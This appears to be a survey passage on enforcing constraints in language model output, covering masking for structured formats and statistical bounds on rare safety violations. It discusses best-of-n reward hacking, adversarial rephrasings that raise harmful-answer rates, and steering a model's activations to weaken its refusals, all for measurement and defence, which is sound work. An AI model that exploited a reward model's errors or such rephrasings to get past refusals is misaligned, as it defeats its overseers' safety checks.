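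In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the reward model often overrates the draft with the highest score. They present a theorem that the average true quality either moves in one direction as the number of drafts, n, grows or has a single turning point.

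They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose the top tenth of drafts by score are good, except for those inside the top 0.1 per cent but outside the top 0.001 per cent, and all other drafts are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good draft about 95 per cent of the time with 50 drafts, 10 per cent of the time with 10,000, and almost always with a million. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak if true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the score rises.

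Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the peak from examples whose true quality is known, and setting n accordingly. Another option is to choose among the n drafts at random, favouring high scores but not always taking the top one. This protects against a bad reward model but loses some of the benefit of a good one.

Performance can start to fall at a small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which 25 per cent of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, and performance fell once N exceeded 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. Combining them can help because a draft that one model scores too highly may be scored correctly by the others. If two checkers each miss 1 per cent of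 violations independently, together they miss only 0.01 per cent, but if they miss the same violations, together they still miss 1 per cent.

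## Masking and other methods that satisfy the constraint by construction

Combining learned checkers makes missed violations rarer but cannot rule them out. For some constraints, a program can prevent violations by checking the text against the rule as the model writes and blocking every token that would make a violation unavoidable.

### Constraints that a program can check from a prefix

Yang and Klein compare FUDGE with Hafez, an earlier poetry system that applies hard rules for meter and rhyme at every step. They note that such a system could complete every couplet correctly, whereas FUDGE succeeded on 44 per cent. They call constraints like meter and rhyme "prefix-checkable", meaning a system can guarantee success by never choosing a word that immediately breaks the rule. A word with the wrong stress pattern breaks the meter as soon as it appears, and a tenth syllable that doesn't rhyme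 breaks the rhyme.

Masking is poorly suited to constraints on topic or formality. Almost any opening can still lead to a text about space, so there is no word to block until the text is nearly over. Similarly, a slangy opening might turn out to be a quotation in a formal essay. If a trained classifier defines formality, a program can check the finished text, but checking whether a prefix could still pass may require searching exponentially many continuations.

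Even for meter and rhyme, blocking immediate violations may not be enough. Suppose a line must have ten syllables and all the available rhymes have two. After nine correct syllables, no word can finish the line, even though it has broken no rule. A strict guarantee therefore needs a program that recognizes every prefix that cannot be completed. For a finite automaton, the program can easily work out in advance which states can still lead to an accepting state. Formats with nested brackets need a parser that also tracks which brackets are still open.

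Masking is reweighted decoding with such a program as the classifier, scoring viable prefixes 1 and doomed ones 0.

### How masking works

JSON is a common format for exchanging data between programs. Suppose that the output must have the form {"x": 12}, with any whole number in place of 12. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It works out from the prefix which part of the format can come next. At the start, this is the opening brace.
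2. It marks every token in the vocabulary as permitted or forbidden. After the colon, for example, it permits digits and forbids letters.
3. It sets the probabilities of the forbidden tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum.
4. It draws a token and updates its position in the format.

Once the number has at least one digit, the closing brace is also permitted, and after the brace only the end marker is.

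Tokens do not always match the symbols of the format. A single token may contain both a quotation mark and a colon, so the program has to check all the characters in each token. The open-source library Outlines saves time by listing the permitted tokens for each automaton state in advance. XGrammar, another library, handles nested structures. Masking slows generation only slightly. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a slowdown of 8 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model.

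### How masking distorts the output

Suppose a form records a customer's mood, and the only permitted entries are "not happy" and "very happy". The base model starts with "not" 80 per cent of the time, but usually follows it with "stated", because most customers didn't mention their mood.

| First token | Base probability | Chance that "happy" follows | Share under masking | Share under exact conditioning |
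|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80% | 20% |
| very | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 80% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid entry, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged. At the second step, masking allows only "happy". Every output is valid, but their proportions are the reverse of what they should be, because masking doesn't adjust for how rarely "not" leads to a valid entry.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. If aₜ is the total base probability of the permitted tokens at step t, then masking produces a valid text x with probability

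q(x) = p(x) / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Masking gives "not happy" a probability of 0.04 / (1 × 0.05) = 0.8 and "very happy" a probability of 0.16 / (1 × 0.8) = 0.2. Exact conditioning would divide both base probabilities by Z = 0.2, giving 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. Token-level rejection with a perfect prefix check has the same distortion as masking. Sequential Monte Carlo can reduce this distortion by weighting the texts.

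In longer texts the distortion can be obvious. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, required a sentence to end with "in the park". Under masking, the output ended "an heavily secured.in the park", because masking had not steered the earlier words towards that ending. Sun and Meel give an example where the word "uses" had to appear on both sides of "and". The masked model wrote a complete sentence, repeated "end" 46 times, and added "and uses" just before the length limit.

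### Banning or requiring a word

Masking can completely remove the word "bad" from a model's output, which fine-tuning cannot do. Kim and colleagues consider a sampler that deletes the token "bad" at every step and rescales the remaining probabilities. The word never appears, but the sampler's distribution differs from the exact conditional distribution, in which openings that tend to lead to "bad" are also less common.

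Masking a word can produce a different distribution from conditioning exactly on its absence. Suppose the constraint bans "malaria", which appears in 60 per cent of the base model's continuations of "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" and in 1 per cent of its other texts. Exact conditioning removes 60 per cent of the probability of texts with this opening and only 1 per cent of the rest, so the opening becomes much rarer. Masking keeps the opening as common as before and makes the model name some other risk.

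A sampler can also require a word, such as "good", by blocking the end marker until the word appears. Every finished text then contains the word, but the block doesn't make the early tokens any more likely to lead to it. Kim and colleagues expect such a sampler to produce longer texts than exact conditioning would. Without further measures, it might also never finish.

### Conditions of the guarantee

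Masking guarantees a valid output only if the constraint code is correct, at least one permitted token is available at every step, and the model has enough tokens left to complete the output.

Even code for a familiar format can be wrong. Kato and Tarashima (2026) point out in *TruncProof* that the JSON grammar in an earlier evaluation did not fully follow the official standard. A less obvious problem with word bans is that the same word can often be spelled with several sequences of tokens, so a program that blocks only the usual sequence can let the word through.

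A permitted token is always available if the program detects every prefix that has no valid completion and the sampler considers the whole vocabulary. Any pruning should therefore come after masking, because pruning first can remove every permitted token.

Ordinary masking systems most clearly fail to meet the condition on length. They permit a token if any valid completion exists, however long. Dang and colleagues observe that a model could keep writing opening braces until it reaches its token limit. Each brace is permitted, but the result is not valid JSON.

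### Finishing within a token limit

The remedy is to permit a token only if the model can still complete a valid output in the tokens that remain. Suppose three braces are open and four tokens remain, each of which can close at most one brace. Another opening brace would leave four braces to close with three tokens, so the program blocks it.

For a finite automaton, Dang and colleagues find these cases with the same backward calculation that gives h in a Markov model, but with yes or no in place of a probability. For example, with one token left, a state is safe if some token leads from it to an approved state.

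Both kinds of masking were tested with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 requests to call a software function, with a limit of 128 tokens. The system used sequential Monte Carlo to generate 4 or 16 texts in parallel.

| Output format | Parallel texts | Valid with ordinary masking | Valid with length-aware masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4 | 95.26% | 100% |
| JSON | 16 | 95.40% | 100% |
| Python-like | 4 | 98.12% | 100% |
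| Python-like | 16 | 99.20% | 100% |

For JSON, quadrupling the number of texts barely helped. Length-aware masking solved the problem with almost no slowdown, taking 1.86 milliseconds per token instead of 1.83.

Kato and Tarashima's TruncProof does the same for nested formats. It uses the parser to estimate the smallest number of tokens needed to complete the output, and blocks any token after which the output could no longer fit within the token limit. They tested it on 100 JSON tasks with a limit only 10 per cent above the length of the reference answer. An output counted as an exact match if it contained the same data as the reference.

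| Method | Valid, Gemma 2 2B | Exact match, Gemma 2 2B | Valid, Llama 2 7B | Exact match, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| XGrammar | 5% | 3% | 11% | 2% |
| Outlines | 36% | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| TruncProof | 100% | 21% | 100% | 2% |
| TruncProof with tree search | 100% | 58% | 100% | 41% |

The other methods have low rates because the token limit was deliberately tight. An earlier evaluation on the same tasks allowed 400 tokens, about six times the average length of the reference answers. Kato and Tarashima attribute most of the failures to spaces and line breaks that the models added for readability.

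In the first four rows, the system always took the most probable permitted token. TruncProof made every output valid but produced no more correct answers than Outlines, so the extra valid outputs were almost all wrong. A model that has used up its space on line breaks can still close the braces, but it can no longer fit in the data. Tree search, which tries several continuations before choosing each token, greatly improved the results because it could detect such problems in advance, but it made generation 11 to 20 times slower.

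### Completion probabilities from a simpler model

Masking rules out prefixes that cannot be completed to satisfy the constraint, but it doesn't account for how likely the remaining prefixes are to lead to text that satisfies it. Ctrl-G, the method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates this probability with a hidden Markov model trained on texts sampled from the language model. It represents the constraint as a finite automaton, calculates the probability under the hidden Markov model that the text will satisfy the constraint after each candidate token, and multiplies this by the language model's probability for that token.

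This calculation is the same as the step-by-step one for Markov models, except that the hidden state replaces the last token. The program does it once, before generation starts, and then averages the results over the hidden states that could have produced the prefix. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the text and the number of transitions in the automaton, and quadratically with the number of hidden states.

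Ctrl-G uses the same formula as FUDGE, but it gives a score of exactly zero to any prefix that can no longer lead to an output satisfying the constraint, because the automaton has no path from that prefix to an accepting state. Errors in the hidden Markov model can therefore distort the output but cannot cause violations. Zhang and colleagues note that if every positive score were replaced by 1, Ctrl-G would become ordinary masking.

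Even rough estimates can remove much of the distortion. In the customer example, suppose that the hidden Markov model estimates the completion probability as 0.1 after "not" and 0.7 after "very", when the true values are 0.05 and 0.8. The products are 0.08 and 0.14, so 36 per cent of the entries are "not happy", compared with 20 per cent under exact conditioning and 80 per cent under masking.

On CommonGen, the keyword task, Ctrl-G with GPT2-large satisfied the constraint every time, while FUDGE did so 47 per cent of the time. Ctrl-G's sentences also overlapped more with human ones, with a BLEU score of 31.5 against 24.6.

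Sun and Meel compared several methods on 500 harder constraints, such as a keyword appearing an even number of times. Without masking, even GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied only 61.2 per cent of them. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the quality of the valid outputs from 1 to 4.

| Method | Valid outputs | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
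| Masking (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Sun and Meel's method | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed without violating the constraint, often because its deterministic automata were so large that it ran out of memory or exceeded the 256-second limit. Sun and Meel's method avoids this by using nondeterministic automata.

Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's slightly higher quality to its exact calculation. This is doubtful because the errors they measured in their own estimates were tiny. The quality ratings cover only valid outputs, and Ctrl-G mostly completed the smaller constraints, which may be easier to satisfy in good prose. The comparison between masking and Sun and Meel's method is fairer because both satisfied all 500 constraints, and the difference in quality between these two is large.

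Other successors improve different parts of the method. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model whose predictions depend on the context. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) replaces the finite automaton with a pushdown automaton, whose stack lets it check nested structures. The stack must be empty after a set number of tokens, so the length limit is part of the constraint.

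Dang and colleagues combine a hidden Markov model with length-aware masking and sequential Monte Carlo. On JSON function calls, with 16 parallel texts, 71.6 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 69.7 per cent for ordinary masking. Each token took about ten times as long to generate as it did without a constraint. When the hidden Markov model had 1,024 states instead of 16,384, 71.5 per cent of the answers were correct and each token took about three times as long as without a constraint.

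On 500 database queries, with a single text, the combination got 56.2 per cent correct and ordinary masking got 59.8. With eight texts, the combination got 69.1 per cent correct and ordinary masking got 67.2. Differences this small could be due to chance.

All these methods need a constraint that a reasonably small automaton can check. Kim and colleagues point out that their method, GUARD, works with any yes-or-no test of a finished text, including tests that would be hard to handle with a hidden Markov model.

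### Locally constrained resampling

Another approach replaces the language model with a simpler one only in the neighbourhood of a particular draft. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, call their method Gen-C. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes a complete draft without any constraint.
2. For each position, the program calculates how likely every token in the vocabulary would be there if the rest of the draft stayed the same.
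3. It treats the positions as independent, which gives a simple distribution over texts similar to the draft.
4. It conditions this distribution on the constraint exactly and draws a valid text from it.
5. It repeats the process, gives each valid text a weight that corrects for the approximation, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

Independence makes step 4 feasible for any constraint that a compact logical circuit can represent, including some for which every deterministic automaton is exponentially large. Gen-C guarantees that every text it returns satisfies the constraint, but these texts follow the exact conditional distribution only as the number of drafts approaches infinity.

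In one experiment, a small neural network had to find the path across a map with the lowest total weight. Without Gen-C, 76.6 per cent of its outputs were valid paths and 62.0 per cent were lowest-weight paths. With Gen-C, all were valid, as the constraint required, but only 78.1 per cent were lowest-weight paths, because the constraint did not cover weight.

Llama 3 8B with Gen-C also solved every Sudoku in a test set, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9 per cent unaided. Llama's perfect score is little evidence of the model's own ability, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution. Once the constraint includes the rules and the given numbers, the only valid text is that solution.

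Gen-C's toxicity test used a list of banned words. A learned classifier then judged several continuations of each prompt. It found at least one toxic continuation for 14.3 per cent of prompts with the unconstrained Llama 3 8B, 12.5 per cent when masking blocked the words, and 11.0 per cent with Gen-C. We would expect Gen-C to do better than masking because it is closer to exact conditioning, which makes texts that lead up to a banned word less likely. But most of the toxicity remained, because a text can be toxic without containing any word on the list.

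### Structured output in practice

Commercial providers sell masking as "structured output". OpenAI promises that responses always follow the developer's format, but safety refusals are an exception, and responses cut off at the token limit may be another. As far as Dang and colleagues know, OpenAI's API, Outlines and XGrammar all use ordinary masking and do not guarantee a valid output within a given token limit. A program that uses these responses should therefore first check whether the model refused or ran out of tokens.

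Nguyen and colleagues measured how often open models produced output in the required format, with and without masking. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of eight names. They either reasoned inside a JSON field or reasoned freely and then gave only the answer in JSON.

| Model | Reasoning in JSON, unmasked | Reasoning in JSON, masked | Free reasoning first, unmasked | Free reasoning first, masked |
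|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.7% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 93.8% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.4% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

The problem is somewhat less severe than the very low unmasked rates suggest. Many of the rejected outputs contained usable JSON after some ordinary text or inside code block markers, and a more lenient parser could have read it.

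Masking should never produce invalid JSON, but Nguyen and colleagues report validity rates below 100 per cent. They do not explain why, but the length limit is the likely cause. They allowed 600 tokens for reasoning, and a model that reasons inside a JSON field produces invalid JSON if it reaches the limit before closing the braces. When masking covered only the short answer at the end, almost every output was valid.

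### Valid form and correct answers

Earlier studies found that models reason worse when they have to write in a strict format, and many attributed this to masking. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking the answer cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the required format stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. In their formula for q(x), masking divides the probability of the correct answer by numbers that are at most 1, so this probability cannot fall.

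The result can hold even when masking severely distorts the probabilities. If "very happy" is the correct entry for a customer, masking raises its probability from 16 to 20 per cent, as the theorem guarantees, but it also raises the probability of "not happy" from 4 to 80 per cent. Without masking, a program could have recognized most of the failures by their invalid form, but masking gives every failure a valid form, so this check no longer detects them.

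In the experiments, a mask that enforced only the format made little difference to models that already followed the format. On a version of the task with four names, Qwen3 8B answered correctly 75.6 per cent of the time when it reasoned in JSON, with or without this mask. Where models did worse in JSON than with free reasoning, the gap often remained with masking in both conditions. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, scored 9.8 per cent in JSON and 65.2 per cent when it reasoned freely first. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the different prompts and formats cause most of the loss.

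A mask can help much more when it uses knowledge about the answer as well as the format. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before answering, it scored 53.6 per cent with a mask for format alone and 71.0 per cent with one that also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", whereas with the stricter mask it answered "oyaa".

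Constraints on the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 81.9 to 84.3 per cent, but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's from 62.2 to 55.6 per cent. The theorem does not cover this case, because the mask changes the reasoning.

It also does not apply when the mask excludes the expected answer. In a test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that permitted only these two words left accuracy almost unchanged. When the mask instead permitted only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", the accuracy of Qwen3 4B fell from 92.6 to 83.4 per cent, even though every output was on the permitted list.

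## Statistical evidence on rare violations

No program can exactly enforce a constraint such as harmlessness, so violations remain possible, and only testing can show how rare they are. Measuring rarer violations takes more tests.

### How violations accumulate

If each output violates the constraint with probability p, independently of the others, then all N outputs satisfy it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

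1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the average number of violations is N × p. At the rate of 2.2 in 100,000 that Redwood Research estimated for its injury filter, this gives:

| Outputs | Average number of violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | almost 100% |

If the violation rate is one in a million, a million outputs contain one violation on average, but the chance of at least one is only about 63 per cent. At a billion outputs a day, the rate would have to be about one in 100 billion to keep the daily chance of any violation below 1 per cent.

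### The rule of three

Suppose that n independent tests find no violation. At a true rate of p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which a clean result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest remaining rate solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a violation.

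The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true violation rate were above 3/n, at least 95 per cent of samples of n outputs would contain a violation. One violation among the n outputs raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/n. A developer who then fixes the fault has a new system, and the count of clean outputs restarts from zero.

The limit also assumes that the checker recognizes every violation in the tests. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

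Showing that even one violation is unlikely takes far more tests than the system will produce outputs. For N outputs to have at most a 5 per cent chance of containing a violation, the probability p that a single output violates the constraint must be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 58 × N tests with no violations, or 58 million for a system that will write a million texts.

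### Clopper–Pearson intervals

When tests find violations, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a range of plausible rates. The upper limit is the rate at which tests would find the observed number of violations or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which they would find that number or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. Whatever the true rate, at least 95 per cent of intervals computed this way contain it.

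| Violations in 10,000 tests | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.81% to 1.2% |

The limit in the first row is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because the two-sided method reserves half of the 5 per cent for errors in the other direction. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the two-sided method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

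A large test can still be imprecise if it finds few violations, because relative precision depends on the number found. Redwood's classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, which gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.30 per cent for the miss rate. If the violation rate scales with the miss rate, the estimate of 2.2 violations per 100,000 outputs could range from about 0.3 to 8.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this kind of test. The user specifies a distribution of prompts. The program draws independent prompts from it, judges the responses, and uses the count of acceptable ones to compute a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable response. The paper reports with 95 per cent confidence that Qwen3 4B has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts, a failure common enough to establish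 with few tests.

### The same average from different prompts

An average violation rate of one in 100,000 can arise in two very different ways:

- Every prompt leads to a violation once in 100,000 outputs.
- One prompt in 100,000 leads to a violation every time, and the others never do.

A model might violate the constraint with probability 1/100,000 on every prompt, or it might violate it every time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others. Tests that each use a new, randomly chosen prompt cannot distinguish these cases, because each test fails with probability 1/100,000 in both. In the first case, anyone who sends a prompt 1,000 times has about a 1 per cent chance of getting a violation. In the second, almost nobody ever gets one, but a user who finds a bad prompt can produce a violation every time.

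Reusing prompts can make a test look stronger than it is. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts, generates 300 outputs for each, and finds no violation. The rule of three seems to give an upper limit of 3/300,000, or one in 100,000, on the violation rate. If every prompt had a violation rate of one in 100,000, the test would indeed find a violation 95 per cent of the time. But if one prompt in 100,000 always failed and the rest never did, the test would miss the bad prompts 99 per cent of the time. For prompts that always fail, the tester has run only 1,000 independent tests, so the limit on their share is 3 in 1,000.

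Real models fall between these extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they compared the single answer produced by always choosing the most probable token with 10,000 random samples. They used a judge model to classify which answers were harmful.

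| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. A request with no harmful answer in 10,000 could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.03 per cent.

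Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. These small changes in wording often shifted the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst of the 25 alternatives.

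### Estimating rates too small to observe

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare violation by drawing texts from a proposal distribution q that violates the constraint more often than the model p under test. To correct for this difference, each violating text x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average over all draws estimates p's violation rate.

Suppose a model produces violating texts with probability 0.00001, and the proposal produces the same texts in the same proportions with probability 0.1. Each violation gets a weight of 0.0001, the ratio of the two probabilities. A thousand draws from the proposal contain about 100 violations, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.00001, with a standard error of about 10 per cent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 11 million draws for the same precision.

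The ideal proposal for importance sampling is the model's distribution conditioned on the text violating the constraint. Every draw would then have a weight equal to the violation rate, so one draw would be enough to determine it. But sampling exactly from this distribution is as hard as exact conditioning on any other property, so testers have to approximate it too.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of such methods and noted that they are related to FUDGE. The models had one, two or four layers and always output the most probable token, so only the input was random. The task was to estimate how often a random input would produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton computed the reference values from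 about 4.3 billion random inputs, so the values at the lowest probabilities are based on only about four occurrences.

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach. The alternative was to fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate into its tail. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the alternative because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't have to find examples of the rare event. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

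*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirms that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, an event with probability one in a million can be broken into six successive steps with probability 1/10 each. When the evaluation penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the best earlier alternative on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, a method that tends to overestimate could do better, and that bias may be acceptable in a safety test.

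Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to complete answers. For the proposal, they make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

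That comparison is weak evidence about much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary samples rarely contain an event with a rate far below one in 10,000. The method also gave estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too small to check by ordinary sampling. If the altered model rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that the original does write, that kind of answer will be missing from most runs and the estimate will be too low.

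Other proposals do not require altering the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The program repeatedly cuts a story short, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the change in a way that favours difficult text. It then corrects for this bias and computes a confidence interval.

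### Forecasting the worst prompts

Estimates for individual prompts can also help predict what happens with many more prompts. If N prompts have violation probabilities p₁ to p_N, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

A few prompts with high probabilities can dominate this result, and a small test may include none of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst prompts in a small test to try to predict how bad the worst prompts in a large deployment will be.

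They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. For many distributions, the most extreme values follow one of a few patterns. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p, for the worst prompt's probability p, by about the same factor. Suppose that −ln p is 16 for the worst of 100 prompts and 8 for the worst of 1,000. The forecast then continues the halving:

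| Prompts | −ln p | Worst prompt's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

In practice, they fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Measuring how often each prompt led to any harmful answer would have taken too many samples, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Some forecasts were far off, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50.

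They also forecast the chance of at least one such answer among as many as 500,000 prompts, which could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one. When the test had 1,000 prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Unlike the rule of three, these forecasts can differ between two tests that both found no violations. But they give no upper limit with a stated confidence. They rely on the assumed pattern continuing beyond the test, and on test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. The largest simulated deployments had about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a real deployment could have a million times as many or more.

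Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their 7,725 rephrased requests, using 30 per cent of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they split the rephrasings at random, so most of the remaining requests were variants of those used to make the predictions.

### Bounds without sampling error

For a single prompt, a program can prove bounds on the violation rate by adding up the probabilities of particular outputs. Suppose it has found valid texts with a total probability of 0.90 and violating texts with a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is unresolved, so the violation rate must be between 2 and 10 per cent. This range needs no confidence level, but it does depend on the checker having classified the texts correctly.

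The method of Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower limit on the violation rate. It searches the tree of possible outputs, starting with probable branches whose activations inside the model resemble those of harmful answers. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the checker used a short list of words. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no violations and gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2 per cent. The tree search gave a proven lower limit of 4 in 10 million.

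That result proves the model can violate the constraint, but the true rate could be thousands of times higher. On another prompt, ordinary sampling found violations and gave a Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 2.4 per cent, while the tree search proved a lower limit of only 4 in a billion. The search is therefore useful mainly when sampling finds no violations.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute upper and lower limits on a prompt's violation rate by repeatedly exploring the most probable unresolved text. They call a prompt safe if its violation rate is provably at most 10 per cent, and risky if it is provably above that. In a toxicity test with 300 prompts and outputs of at most 32 tokens, Qwen3 4B was safe on 142 prompts and risky on 54, and the other 104 remained undecided. Proving a rate below one in a million would require resolving all but a millionth of the probability,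 and the number of texts to explore grows exponentially with length.

Wadhwa and colleagues extend the result to a whole distribution of prompts by drawing prompts at random and computing a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the share that is risky. In a privacy test, they found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models.

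### Certified risk control

Some systems come with an upper limit on risk that their developers call certified. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) gives such a limit for a language model paired with a guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text. The guardrail checks each claim as the language model writes it. If the guardrail flags a claim, the system deletes it and tries again.

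The certificate bounds the average score of the system's outputs, where an output's score is 1 minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to the label "safe". Kang and colleagues run the system on a set of calibration prompts, average the scores, and add a margin that depends on the number of prompts and a chosen failure probability δ. If deployment prompts come from the same distribution, the true average is below this sum with confidence 1 − δ.

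If every calibration score is zero, one of the two formulas gives a limit of 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 0.05, this is approximately the rule of three again, and with 1,000 prompts the limit is 0.3 per cent. If the average score is 5 per cent, the limit for the same number of prompts is just under 7 per cent.

Kang and colleagues prove a limit only on the average risk across outputs, although they word their theorem as if it limited the risk of each one. A violation that the guardrail confidently labels safe adds almost nothing to that average, no matter how many people would call it harmful.

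A second theorem can be used to select settings that keep the average below a target. It divides δ among all the settings being considered, because trying many would otherwise make it likely that one passes by luck. In tests with a target of 10 per cent, every certified setting stayed below it. Kang and colleagues do not give δ or the number of calibration prompts, so we cannot tell how demanding these tests were.

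They also state that the system reproduces the exact conditional distribution when it runs without an extra resampling step for difficult cases. In general it does not, because rejecting one claim at a time distorts the distribution in the same way as rejecting single tokens.

### When deployment differs from testing

All the limits based on sampled prompts apply only to the distribution those prompts came from. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release, but they acknowledge that people may start using a model in new ways. Kang and colleagues warn that new kinds of queries and new attacks could invalidate their certificate.

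A moderate shift from test prompts to deployment prompts weakens the limit that testing places on the violation rate. If no prompt is more than C times as common in deployment as in testing, the violation rate is at most C times as high, because each prompt's contribution to the average grows by at most that factor. If C is 1,000, a limit of one in a million becomes one in 1,000. Testing provides no limit for prompts that it could never have drawn.

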